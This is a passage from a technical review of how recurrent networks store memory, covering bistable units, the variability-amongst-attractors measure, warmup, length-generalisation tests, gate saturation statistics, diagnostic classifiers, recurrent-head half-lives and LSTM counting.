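The best network to test is an nBRC trained with $N = 200$, a setting at which the GRU failed and the network must hold all five values for at least 200 steps. The test would require several training runs, because the reported error at this setting varied widely between runs.

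The easiest improvement is to record many sequences instead of one. A thousand sequences provide 5,000 relevant inputs, and each can be aligned and compared with irrelevant inputs at the same step. The number of flags should also vary. If the bistable share grows because the network has more to store, it should be higher at step 300 after five flags than after two. If it drifts with time, the number of flags should make no difference. A network trained only on sequences with five flags may behave oddly when given two, so the training set should include both.

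Two comparison networks would show how much of the pattern is related to memory. The first is the same network before training. Its random weights already make the gains and retention factors respond to the flag, and about half its units already have gains above 1, so only what training adds needs explaining. The second is a network trained to output each flagged value immediately and then forget it, so it must detect the flag but has nothing to store. If its retention factors drop just as sharply, the drop is not a sign of storage. A variant would use two kinds of flag in one network, one marking values to recall and the other marking steps that the network only has to count.

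These recordings would narrow down the explanations, but showing that the network uses the mechanism requires an intervention. One option is to take two sequences with flags at the same steps but different values, and swap part of the network's state between them after the last relevant input. One run would swap only the units that have two stable states under their actual input, and another would swap an equal number of other units. If the network recalls the other sequence's values in the first run and the original values in the second, the bistable units hold the values. Swapping the entire state would prove nothing, because the state is the network's only link to the past and the output would have to follow it. A stricter test would transfer only the choice of stable state, leaving each unit's position relative to that state unchanged. If the recalled values still change, the choice carries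 the information; if not, the detail is in the graded part of the state.

Swapping can show which units matter, but not whether their stability preserves the information. To test that, the experimenter has to change the gain. Capping it at 1 is too weak a test. With a gain of exactly 1, a retention factor of 0.7 and no input, a state of 0.86 shrinks only to about 0.16 in 200 steps. It would still have the right sign, so the output might still be correct.

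In a stronger test, the experimenter would select the units whose gains are above 1 after the last relevant input, hold their gains at 0.5 for 100 steps, and then release them. This almost completely erases the state of a unit with a retention factor of 0.7, but units with retention factors near 0.99 would need a longer hold or a lower gain. Units with gains below 1 keep their own gains, so values that fade slowly in those units should largely survive. As a control, the experimenter would hold the selected gains at 1.9 for the same 100 steps, which disturbs the units but preserves their two stable states. If the network recalls the values after the control but not after the reduction to 0.5, its memory depends on gains above 1. If it recalls them equally well in both cases, something other than bistability was holding them.

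## Counting the stable states a network can reach, and testing memory at greater lengths

Counting feedback gains works only for cells that have such a gain, and it treats each unit separately. Lambrechts and colleagues, three of whom had designed the bistable cells, developed a test for whole networks. They start a network from many different states, hold its input constant, let it run, and count the different states it ends up in. The test works for any recurrent network, including an ordinary GRU or LSTM. They released a preprint in 2021 and published a revised article in *Neural Networks* in 2023.

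### Variability amongst attractors

The authors call their measure variability amongst attractors (VAA). They compute it in four steps:

1. Draw a batch of input sequences from the task's data, run the network on each one up to a randomly chosen step, and keep the state it has reached.
2. Draw one input at random from a standard normal distribution.
3. Starting from each of the kept states, feed the network this same input for $M$ steps.
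4. Count two final states as the same attractor if the distance between them is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$, set to 0.0001.

For a batch of $n$ states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a constant input $u$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{VAA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of states in the batch, including $x_i$ itself, that finish within $\varepsilon$ of where $x_i$ finishes. States that share an attractor add up to exactly 1 in this sum, so the sum is the number of attractors reached. VAA is therefore 1 if every state finishes somewhere different, and $1/n$ if they all finish in the same place. The authors average it over ten batches, with a new random input for each.

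For example, suppose a single tanh unit with a self-weight of 2 is started from 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.6. With a constant input of 0, the first three runs settle at 0.9575 and the last at −0.9575, so the values of $m_i$ are 3, 3, 3 and 1. Their reciprocals sum to 2, and VAA is 2/4 = 0.5. With a constant input of 0.6, the unit has only one stable state, so all four runs end there and VAA is 0.25. If the constant input is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the unit is bistable about 41 per cent of the time, so its average VAA would be about 0.35.

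VAA takes its starting states from real sequences, so it leaves out stable states that the task never leads to. But the authors acknowledge that the constant input is artificial. They also note that a network can score as if it had several attractors when it settles into a repeating cycle or has a continuous line of stable states.

VAA also doesn't depend on what the attractors store. A network that has to remember the first number in a sequence of noise could instead store the latest noise value in its stable states. It would fail the task but could have just as high a VAA. Comparing pairs of sequences, as suggested above for the denoising task, would reveal this. In a network that does the task, changing the first number should change where the network settles, but changing the noise should not.

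### VAA during training

Lambrechts and colleagues measured VAA repeatedly while training networks on tasks that need long memory. Each training curve in the article comes from five runs, or three for the reinforcement learning task. In the preprint, every curve comes from three runs.

One task was the copy task, in which the network must recall the first number in a sequence of noise. On sequences of 50 steps, GRUs and minimal gated units (MGUs, a simpler, one-gate version of the GRU) began to reduce their error only when their VAA rose. Ordinary LSTMs failed to learn, and their VAA rose late and only a little.

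LSTMs did much better with chrono initialisation, which sets the gate biases before training according to the range of time scales expected in the data (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018, *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*). Each unit receives a random time scale $\tau$ from this range. Its forget gate starts with a bias of $\log(\tau - 1)$ and its input gate with the negative of that. When the rest of each gate's input is zero, the retention factor is $1 - 1/\tau$ and the input gate is $1/\tau$, so the two gates add up to 1, as they always do in a GRU (*A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2026). Chrono initialisation is designed to produce slow decay, not stable states. Yet the VAA of these LSTMs rose as their error fell, and the paper reporting these results concludes that the method inadvertently promotes multistability.

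Results were similar on the denoising task, with sequences of 200 steps. In each of five GRU runs plotted separately, the error started to fall only after VAA had risen above its minimum. The preprint shows three LSTMs with chrono initialisation, and only the one whose VAA rose and stayed high learned the task well.

The reinforcement learning task is a T-maze. At the start of a corridor, an agent sees a signal indicating which way to turn at the far end, and it must remember the signal until it gets there. For GRU agents in a corridor of length 200, average reward and VAA rose together.

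This is good evidence that multistability and learning tend to appear at the same time, but weaker evidence that one causes the other, because larger recurrent weights can both create stable states and let error signals travel further back in time. Stable states also aren't enough for learning. In the article, the BRC became multistable but still failed to reduce its error on the copy task, although it had been one of the best cells in the preprint.

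### Warmup

The next experiment deliberately raised multistability before training, using a procedure called warmup, to see whether learning improved. VAA can't guide gradient descent directly, because two final states count as either the same or different, and a small change in the weights usually doesn't change which. Warmup therefore replaces this yes-or-no comparison with a smooth one. If $d$ is the distance between two final states after a tanh, the pair contributes $\min(1, \varepsilon/d)$ to the count $m_i$, which is 1 when the states coincide and nearly 0 when they are far apart.

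Warmup uses 100 gradient steps to push this smoothed VAA towards 0.95 in every layer. The settling period starts short and grows to at most 200 steps. Ordinary training on the task follows.

On the copy task, GRUs, LSTMs and MGUs with the usual starting weights had average errors above 0.5 after 50 passes through the data. After warmup, their errors were below 0.001, even with sequences of 600 steps. Higher warmup targets led to lower errors on this task, which makes it less likely that warmup helped merely by disturbing the starting weights.

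On denoising with $N = 100$, the advantage remained after the authors had tuned the size, learning rate and other settings of each network separately. They also tested a version in which they warmed up only half of each layer:

| Cell | Usual start | Warmup | Warmup of half of each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.9970 ± 0.0089 | 0.0010 ± 0.0009 | 0.0004 ± 0.0001 |
| GRU | 0.2656 ± 0.4593 | 0.0002 ± 0.0001 | 0.0002 ± 0.0001 |
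| MGU | 0.3356 ± 0.5695 | 0.0003 ± 0.0002 | 0.0003 ± 0.0000 |
| LSTM with chrono initialisation | 0.0003 ± 0.0002 | 0.0004 ± 0.0002 | 0.0004 ± 0.0003 |

The spread in the first column suggests that most GRUs and MGUs solved the task without warmup and a few failed completely. Warmup therefore seems to have made success reliable for these cell types rather than making it possible.

Warmup didn't improve performance on permuted sequential MNIST, and it made GRUs and LSTMs worse. In this task, a network receives the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time, in a fixed shuffled order, and must identify the digit. The paper attributes the result to the task's need to combine many inputs, which relies on the movement of the state before it settles. Warming up only half of each layer was meant to provide both this movement and stable states. It did particularly well on a version that adds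 472 blank lines after the image, where the network must first combine the pixels and then remember the result.

Warmup is an intervention, so it supports a causal claim that the training curves can't. The claim is that networks that start with many stable states learn long-memory tasks more easily. This doesn't show whether the trained network still depends on those states, and the paper reports that training occasionally removes them.

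Warmup also tends to preserve the influence of early inputs, and therefore the gradients that carry error signals back to them, because it keeps different states apart for up to 200 steps, whether or not those states are truly stable. Chrono initialisation preserves these gradients too, through slow decay, and in the table it works about as well as warmup. Longer-lasting gradients may therefore account for much of warmup's benefit.

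### Slow decay that looks like a stable state

VAA is computed from a finite run, so a network that forgets slowly enough can appear multistable. Suppose two states start a distance of 1 apart and the difference between them is multiplied by 0.999 at each step. After 2,000 steps they are still 0.135 apart, more than a thousand times the tolerance. They would count as different attractors, although both are converging to the same one.

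The preprint used a settling period of 2,000 steps for the copy and denoising tasks, so decay with any factor above about 0.9954 can be mistaken for multistability. This is a serious problem for chrono initialisation, whose longest time scale the preprint set to 600 on the copy task. That setting gives some units a starting retention factor of about 0.998. At that rate, 3.6 per cent of a difference remains after 2,000 steps, so these LSTMs could have had a high VAA before training.

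The article extended the period to 10,000 steps, which raises the limit to about 0.9991. At the starting value just mentioned, less than one ten-millionth of a difference would remain. The high VAA in the article therefore needs another explanation, such as true stable states or retention factors that training has pushed even closer to 1. A factor of 0.9999, for example, would still leave 37 per cent. Measuring VAA again after 100,000 steps would be a simple check, because slowly decaying differences would mostly disappear while the number of true attractors would stay the same.

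### A unit with persistent memory by construction

De Geeter and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by designing a unit that can't forget gradually. This is the bistable memory recurrent unit (BMRU) mentioned earlier, and its full update rule is

$$\hat{h}_t = W_x x_t, \quad \beta_t = |W_\beta x_t|, \quad z_t = H(|\hat{h}_t| - \beta_t)$$

$$h_t = z_t \odot S(\hat{h}_t) \odot \alpha + (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1}$$

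Here $\hat{h}_t$ is the unit's weighted input and $\beta_t$ is the limit on its size. The step function $H$ is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 when it is negative, and $S$ gives the sign. The retention factor $1 - z_t$ can therefore only be 0 or 1, so the unit either keeps its old state exactly or replaces it with $\alpha$ or $-\alpha$. The rule comes from a simplified BRC, under the assumption that the cell settles completely between one input and the next.

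The gate depends only on the current input, so a computer can calculate the gates for all steps at once. This makes training on long sequences much faster than with a GRU. Linear recurrent models offer the same advantage, but they have only fading memory. For example, the linear recurrent unit (LRU) multiplies each component of its state at every step by a learned constant whose magnitude is below 1, then adds a weighted input, so it has exactly one resting state for any constant input.

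The BMRU's persistent memory makes it harder to train. *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs* (Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to the unit's updates. Each update erases the old state completely, so no error signal can pass back through it. On MNIST digits presented pixel by pixel, a single layer of 32 BMRUs reached about 30 per cent accuracy. A variant that adds $\pm\alpha$ to the old state instead of replacing it reached 96 per cent.

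De Geeter and colleagues compared BMRU and LRU networks on the flagged copy task. Both networks had an error that rounds to 0.00 when trained on sequences of 100 steps, so the scores alone did not show that one network's memory was persistent and the other's was fading.

They then ran these networks, without further training, on sequences of up to 100,000 steps. The LRU networks did badly on the longer sequences. With weak noise, the BMRU networks were as accurate at 100,000 steps as at 100. With noise as strong as in training, their error grew with length, because the noise was occasionally large enough to overwrite the stored values.

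### Why length separates the two kinds of memory

A fading memory can be accurate at the length used in training because the output layer can rescale what is left, but the same rescaling is wrong at other lengths. With a decay factor of 0.999, for example, a value after 1,000 steps is only 41 per cent of its size after 100 steps. If the output layer still applied the correction for 100 steps, the mean squared error would be about 0.35, even without noise. A value stored as one of several stable states needs no correction that depends on the delay.

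Testing memory at greater lengths measures the network's behaviour. If a network still answers correctly after a wait a thousand times longer than any in training, whatever its answer depends on has not faded much. VAA shows only that the network can end up in different states, which may be unrelated to its answers.

Training on short sequences and testing on long ones separates the question of how a network remembers from the question of what it can learn. When De Geeter and colleagues trained networks on 300 steps instead, the LRU's error was 0.99, about the same as if it had learned nothing. But a decay factor of 0.999 would preserve 74 per cent of a value over 300 steps, so the LRU probably failed to learn a solution that its architecture permits.

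The group had already used this approach on the T-maze. *Using multistability to solve fading memory problems in reinforcement learning* (De Geeter, 2021) found that nBRC agents trained on a short maze also played correctly on longer ones. *On the Importance of Multistability for Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bakija, De Geeter and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a theory and a larger experiment.

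Their theory concerns an agent that has to give the right answer after a wait of any length. In a monostable network under constant input, the states left by two different signals become more and more alike, until the agent can no longer tell them apart. This assumes that the agent can't respond to arbitrarily small differences. A number that shrinks by 0.1 per cent per step never changes sign, so with unlimited precision its sign would preserve one readable bit forever, but noise or rounding would eventually make that bit unreadable.

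Bakija and colleagues trained 30 GRU, 30 BRC and 30 nBRC agents on mazes of length 1 to 3, where either kind of memory is enough. They used VAA to classify the trained networks and tested them on mazes of up to a million steps. They classified 73 of the 90 as bistable, including 19 of the 30 GRUs, although the training did not require such lasting memory. They conclude that multistability is necessary for agents to succeed at every length, and that it is also sufficient on this simple task.

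Bistability alone is not sufficient for an agent to solve the task. In a maze of length 100, most agents reached the junction, but about half of those then turned at random. There were too few monostable networks to account for all these failures, so some bistable agents must have failed too. This is consistent with the theory, which also requires each signal to put the network in a different basin of attraction and the agent to act on the difference.

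A network can fail on longer sequences even if its memory doesn't fade, as the BMRU does under strong noise. Suppose a unit ignores any noise value within four standard deviations of zero. Over 100 steps, the chance that noise resets it is about 0.6 per cent, which training would hardly penalise. Over 100,000 steps, a reset is almost certain. The test with weak noise is useful because it removes the overwriting but keeps the long wait.

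A network can also remember perfectly and still fail because it enters states that did not occur in training. Brandoit and colleagues trained their additive variant to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. This unit can easily keep a running count, and the count never fades. But on longer sequences the count reaches values that the output layer was not trained on, and the network fails to convert them into odd or even.

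Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, found something similar in language models with linear recurrences, such as Mamba-2. Some of these models get much worse on texts longer than those they were trained on. They measured how much a model's prediction changes when the early part of the text is removed, and found that the failing models forgot too little and depended too much on distant words. About 500 further training steps, starting from states left over from other texts, let models trained on texts of roughly 2,000 words or word pieces handle texts of 128,000.

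Even when a network passes, a finite test can only put an upper limit on how fast its memory fades. A decay factor of 0.999999 would leave about 90 per cent of a value after 100,000 steps. That is as good as a stable state for most practical purposes, but the mechanism is different. The test also can't show where in the network the memory is held. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) pairs long runs with direct interventions on a reinforcement learning agent that carries a fixed-size summary of its past from one segment of experience to the next. Agents with different kinds of memory performed alike at the training length, but their performance diverged in longer runs. Clearing the summary, blocking it, and transplanting it from one run to another showed that the agent's decisions depended on what the summary contained.

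## How often gates are open or shut: saturation statistics in LSTMs and GRUs

LSTMs and GRUs have gates so that they can hold information, which makes the gates an obvious thing to record. Karpathy and colleagues introduced the saturation counts described earlier as a simple way to summarise these recordings.

They trained networks with one to three layers to predict the next character in two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux operating system (6.2 million). They then ran the networks on text held back from training and plotted each gate as a dot. One coordinate is the fraction of steps at which the gate is below 0.1 ("left-saturated"), and the other is the fraction at which it is above 0.9 ("right-saturated"). A gate that always stays between these values lies at the origin.

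Several of the LSTM's forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. The authors describe these cells as nearly perfect integrators, which keep their old value and add to it. No forget gate spent most of its time below 0.1, so no cell behaved like a unit in a feed-forward network, which has no memory. Training must have produced the saturation, because the initial weights were all between −0.08 and 0.08, which puts every gate near 0.5.

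The first layer's gates were mostly in the middle range, while those in the other two layers were usually near 0 or 1. The authors found this in all their models and said they struggled to explain it. In the GRU, the first layer's reset gates were rarely above 0.9 and its update gates rarely below 0.1, which they took as a sign that the layer was purely feed-forward. These statistics are not enough to show that. In their version of the GRU, a feed-forward unit needs an update gate near 1 and a reset gate near 0. An update gate below 0.1 keeps more than 90 per cent of the old state, so the first layer's units rarely kept that much, but a unit that kept half its state at every step would also fit the statistics.

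The study's best-known example is a cell that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks. It did so for about 230 characters, although training carried error signals back over only 100. The authors suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and then generalised. They did not test whether removing the cell made the predictions worse, but they did show that the network's predictions depend on fairly distant text. In the Linux code, the LSTM predicted closing braces better than a statistical model that uses only the last 20 characters. Its advantage grew until the opening brace was about 60 characters back, then slowly shrank. The network therefore uses some memory longer than 20 characters, but these results don't identify which cells or gates provide it.

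### How long a saturated gate can hold a value

If nothing new enters a unit and its retention factor stays at $r$, its value halves every

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln r}$$

steps. This half-life rises steeply as $r$ approaches 1:

| Retention factor | Half-life (steps) | Left after 230 steps | Input to the gate's sigmoid | Slope of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | almost nothing | 2.2 | 0.09 |
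| 0.99 | 69 | 10% | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.997 | 231 | 50% | 5.8 | 0.003 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 79% | 6.9 | 0.001 |

A cell would need a forget gate value of about 0.997 to keep half its value through the 230-character quotation using that gate alone. A gate value of 0.91 also counts as right-saturated, but a cell with that gate value forgets within a word or two. The claim by Karpathy and colleagues that right-saturated forget gates mark cells with very long memories therefore holds only for gates far above the threshold.

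Such gates may be hard to learn. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the sigmoid is nearly flat where its output is close to 1, so gradient descent changes the gate's weights very slowly there. Each tenfold increase in half-life makes the slope about ten times smaller, as the last column of the table shows.

The fraction of time a gate spends saturated also hides brief resets. A forget gate that sits at 0.999 for 99 steps and drops to 0.01 on the hundredth is right-saturated 99 per cent of the time, yet it erases nearly all of the cell's stored value once every hundred steps.

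A forget gate that stays high may not preserve a value, because the input gate can keep adding to it. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) makes this point about an LSTM whose forget gates rose during training for tokens (words or other symbols) that carried no relevant information. The gate average could not establish that the state was preserved, so the paper also measured how much the hidden state changed at each token. It changed less at the uninformative tokens, which is better evidence that the state was preserved.

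The opposite mistake is to assume that a cell with a low forget gate must forget. Consider a single LSTM cell whose forget gate is always 0.5 and whose input and output gates are always 0.8, with its own output fed back through a weight of 2:

$$c_t = 0.5\,c_{t-1} + 0.8\tanh(2h_{t-1}), \quad h_t = 0.8\tanh(c_t)$$

This cell has two stable states, at about 1.42 and −1.42, so it can hold one bit indefinitely. It loses half its value at every step, and the feedback restores that half. All three of its gates would lie at the origin of a saturation plot.

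### From counting to decoding

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, applied saturation plots to a much smaller network, a GRU with 15 units that read arithmetic expressions such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" one symbol at a time and had to output the result. They trained 20 such networks and analysed the best one.

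Their GRU follows the original convention, so a right-saturated update gate keeps the old state. Some units kept their state much of the time, and a few did so more often in longer expressions. Several reset gates were mostly shut. The authors found these results hard to interpret. The plots suggest which units might serve as memory, but not what those units store. They also can't reveal information spread over several units.

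Hupkes and colleagues therefore developed the diagnostic classifier. The researcher chooses a variable that the network might be tracking and works out its correct value at every step, then trains a simple model to predict that value from the network's hidden state. If the model succeeds on new sequences, the hidden state contains the information in a form that a simple model can decode.

They used this method to compare two ways of doing the arithmetic. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total and tracks whether the next number should be added or subtracted. After the word "three" in "( five minus ( ( two minus three ) plus seven ) )", the recursive strategy should hold −1, the value of the inner bracket, while the cumulative strategy should hold 6. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, a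 linear classifier's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones.

The classifiers are much more informative than the saturation plots, because the two hypotheses predict different numbers and only those of the cumulative strategy fit well. The fit wasn't perfect, since the decoded total drifted smoothly where this strategy predicts jumps. The classifiers also did poorly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, which should be easier under the cumulative strategy.

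Decoding still shows only that the state contains the running total, because the classifier is trained to find it and the rest of the network may not use it. The last step is an exception, since the network's own output layer computes the answer from the state there. To show that the network uses the running total, an experimenter would have to change it inside the state partway through an expression and check that the answer changes by the same amount. A classifier's failure is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be encoded in a form that a linear model can't decode.

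The authors warn that decoding from gates is riskier than decoding from hidden states. A gate affects the network only through a multiplication and further nonlinear steps, so decoding it properly may require a more complex classifier, which may compute features that the network never uses.

### Guided networks and binary gates

Two later studies compared gate statistics between networks trained in different ways.

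Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019), in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, trained GRU networks to apply one lookup table to a string of three binary digits and a second table to the result. Each table turns one such string into another. Half the networks received extra training on which part of the input to attend to at each step. On the hardest test, with new combinations of tables, these networks answered about 82 per cent of cases correctly and the others about 1 per cent.

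In the ordinary networks, the update gates were mostly near 0, which keeps the old state in this version of the GRU. In the part of the guided networks that produces the output, some update gates were often near 1, which lets new information in. The authors suggest that these gates selectively let in the input relevant to the current step.

The saturation plot alone can't support this, because it shows how often a gate opens but not when. In the same study, linear classifiers could identify the current table from the output part's gates with 96 per cent accuracy in the guided networks, against about 50 per cent in the ordinary ones, so the guided networks' gates do vary with the table. But the extra training directs attention to the current table, so the gates may just be responding to what the attention supplies.

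The study's interventions don't settle the matter, because none of them changed the gates alone. In one, the authors kept only the 5 per cent of units with the strongest connections. Accuracy fell from 82 to 12 per cent, then rose to 93 per cent after retraining. They conclude that the weakly connected units are not crucial, but the fall before retraining shows that the original network depended on some of them. The recovery shows that a small network can learn the task.

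Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, went further and changed the gates. They had found that most input and forget gates were in the middle range in an ordinary LSTM translating from German to English. They call such gates ambiguous, since a gate is supposed to let information through or block it. To reduce this ambiguity, they add random noise to the input of both kinds of gate during training. The noise makes the output of a gate in the middle range unpredictable, so the network learns to push its gates towards 0 or 1.

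The new networks performed slightly better. On German-to-English translation, they scored 31.95 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while the ordinary LSTM scored 31.00. In the sentences examined, forget gate values tended to be low at punctuation, conjunctions and clause boundaries.

These results show that an LSTM can translate well without graded input and forget gates, but not that graded gates do nothing in an ordinary LSTM. A forget gate of 0.5 also has a clear meaning, since it gives the stored value a half-life of one step. The recordings also cover only a first layer, where Karpathy and colleagues had found the least saturation.

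Their own compression test suggests that the ordinary network does need finely adjusted gates. When they rounded all the weights of the input and forget gates to one of five values, the ordinary LSTM's score fell from 31.00 to 21.97, while the new network's fell only from 31.95 to 31.44. The rounding intervenes directly on the gates, but it alters all of them at once, so it can't show which ones matter for memory. In a separate test on predicting English text, similar rounding made the ordinary LSTM only slightly worse.

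### Inferring short memory from missing saturation

Rajendran, Meert and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Distributed Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors*, used gate saturation to infer whether an LSTM's cells store information for long, which they did not observe directly. Their two-layer LSTM receives 128 successive measurements of a radio signal and identifies which of 11 methods the transmitter used to encode its data. In a saturation plot for a single signal, none of the first layer's forget gates spent much time above 0.9, and they write that this "confirms that the cells do not store information for long term".

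The absence of saturation is more informative than its presence. A cell whose forget gate never exceeds 0.9 can't hold a value passively for long, because at most about a millionth of it is left after 128 steps. But the cell can still store information by feeding its output back, as in the example with a forget gate of 0.5. The network's first layer may well have had only short memory, since many of its cell values followed the changes in the signal, but a plot of one signal's gate values can't confirm this.

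Inserting a disturbance and measuring how long its effect lasts would be a more direct test, and would cover feedback as well as passive retention. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition*, did this by adding a burst of noise to recorded speech and comparing the cell values with those from the clean recording. In the LSTM, some cell values differed until almost the end of the recording. In the GRU, the effect lasted only a few steps. In both networks, it lasted longer in higher layers.

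### Do higher layers remember for longer?

The radio study and the noise test both fit the layer difference that Karpathy and colleagues reported, possibly because the first layer receives input that changes at every step, while higher layers receive signals that the layers below have combined over time. A simpler possibility is that first layers often receive very little input, which may rarely push their gates to extremes. Each character in the 2015 study contributes one weight to each gate, and the radio network receives two numbers per step. This can't be the whole explanation, because the translation network's first layer received 256 numbers for each word and its gates were still mostly in the middle range.

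More recent language models don't all show the same pattern. In *GatedFWA* (2025), which adds a decaying memory to attention over a window of recent text, the retention factors varied widely in the lower layers and were close to 1 in the deeper layers. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports a much smaller difference, with half-lives of about 7 to 12 tokens in the first six layers and 9 to 15 in the last six. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025), the gate that controls how strongly new input enters the state had larger values in deeper layers, especially when the input repeated slowly. A larger value also makes the old state decay faster in Mamba, which suggests that its deeper layers forget faster, unlike those of the other two models.

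### Half-lives in the language models of 2026

Many recent language models replace most of their attention layers with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. Each layer contains many heads, which are separate memories that work in parallel, and each head stores a matrix $S_t$:

$$D_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \quad S_t = D_t + \beta_t k_t (v_t - D_t^\top k_t)^\top$$

The first step shrinks the old matrix by the retention factor $\alpha_t$, a single number for the whole head. The second step moves the value stored under the key $k_t$ towards a new value $v_t$, with strength $\beta_t$.

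Researchers now usually report how long such a head retains information, which avoids the problem with the 0.9 threshold. Some papers give a half-life, the time to fall to 50 per cent, while others give the time to fall to 37 per cent, which is 1.44 times as long. *FlashQLA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the time to fall to about 0.005 per cent, which is 14.4 half-lives. It reports that 67 per cent of the heads in the language model Qwen3.8-27B have windows shorter than 8,000 tokens, which means half-lives shorter than about 560 tokens.

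In *GateSight*, Li, Lou and Li (2026) measured half-lives for all 2,304 Gated DeltaNet heads in the same model. The median was about 24 tokens, and 293 heads had half-lives of 1,000 tokens or more. A half-life of 24 tokens requires an average retention factor of about 0.97, so the typical head would count as saturated by the 2015 criterion, as would the slowest heads. The figures for the slowest heads are partly extrapolations, because the documents were only 750 to 1,250 tokens long.

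The order of the heads by half-life was almost identical from one document to another, and most of it could be predicted from the model's weights without running the model. *STEPQuant* (2026) sorted a Qwen model's heads into short, middle and long half-lives using encyclopedia text, and found that 94 per cent stayed in the same class on web text and 90 per cent on programming problems. A half-life in these models is therefore mostly a fixed property of the head. It measures how long the head could hold something, but is little evidence of what the head holds in a particular text.

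In these heads, unlike in LSTM cells, a short half-life rules out long storage. The layer computes $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ from its input and not from $S_{t-1}$, so a head can't use its own contents to renew what it has lost. Lin and colleagues rely on this to save computation by calculating the state of quickly decaying heads from recent text alone, and they report that the resulting error is small in practice. The rest of the model may still retain information from the older text and supply it to these heads again.

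A half-life also has to be compared with its value before training. In *On the Importance of Gating* (2026), the time scales of Mamba models that started from different settings already spanned five orders of magnitude before training, so a wide range of time scales is not by itself a sign of learning. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a clearer effect of training in a language model with units that keep a decaying record of whether some feature has occurred. These units started with retention factors of about 0.99, a half-life of 69 tokens, and training reduced their median half-life to 1.5 tokens.

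Long half-lives are harder to interpret, because a head may be able to hold information that the model never uses. Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, trained a small model with 15 memory heads of the same design. After training, six had retention times of 1 to 3 tokens and nine had times of 5 to 322. Wang says an ablation would be needed to show whether the model uses the slow heads for long-range prediction, but the study did not include one. A version trained without the memory heads predicted text much worse, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the slow heads from that of the fast ones.

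Li, Lou and Li ran an ablation of this kind on Qwen3.8-27B's attention heads, whose outputs also pass through gates. Switching off the 48 heads, out of 384, with the lowest average gate values reduced next-token prediction accuracy by a quarter to a half as much as switching off 48 random heads. For these gates, the average was therefore a useful guide to how much the model depended on a head. A similar test of the half-lives would be to switch off the 293 slowest recurrent heads and compare the damage to the model's use of nearby and distant information with the damage from switching off 293 random ones.

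## Values predicted by theory: counters in LSTMs and reflections in linear recurrent networks

Gate statistics are hard to interpret because no theory predicts their values. For example, no hypothesis required or ruled out the measured median half-life of 24 tokens. In the two cases below, researchers had a proof that a network can do a task if some state variable behaves in a particular way, and then recorded that variable in trained networks. The first variable is an LSTM cell that counts. The second is a number in a linear recurrent network that has to be close to 2.

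### Why an LSTM can count without limit and a GRU can't

*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) examines which recurrent networks can count without limit if they read one symbol per step and store numbers with finite precision, as real computers do.

An LSTM can count using its cell value. When its forget and input gates are both 1, a candidate of 1 raises the cell value by 1 and a candidate of −1 lowers it by 1. Closing only the input gate keeps the count, and closing both gates resets it to 0. These settings lie at the extremes of the ranges of σ and tanh, so large weights are enough to approximate them, and the same settings work at any count. The cell value has no upper limit because tanh bounds only the copy that the cell outputs.

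A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so the state stays in that range and, at finite precision, can take only a finite number of values. A GRU could still count to 100 in steps of 0.01, but its gates would have to change with the count. If the update gate gives the old state a weight of 0.98, a candidate of 1 moves the state from 0.50 to 0.51. With the same weight, moving from 0.80 to 0.81 would take a candidate of 1.3, which is out of range, so the weight has to fall to 0.95 or lower. Weiss and colleagues therefore expected a GRU to learn to count only about as far as its training examples required.

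Whether a network can count without limit depends on whether it squashes its state. A simple RNN with no gates can also count without limit if it uses ReLU instead of tanh. ReLU sets negative values to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The network needs two units per counter, one for increases and one for decreases.

### The recorded counters

The test used two sets of strings. The first, $a^nb^n$, contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The second, $a^nb^nc^n$, adds an equal number of c's. One counter is enough for the first set. It goes up at each a, down at each b, and should end at 0. The second set needs two counters, one comparing the a's with the b's and the other comparing the b's with the c's.

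They trained LSTMs and GRUs with a single layer of ten units to accept strings in the set and reject others. The training strings went up to $n = 100$ for the first set and $n = 50$ for the second. The results at different lengths, some of them within the training range, were:

| Strings | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | correct up to $n = 256$, then accepts one b too many | accepts one b too many from $n = 39$, rejects correct strings from $n = 199$ |
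| $a^nb^nc^n$ | correct up to $n = 100$, rejects correct strings from $n = 121$ | already accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's, rejects correct strings from $n = 64$ |

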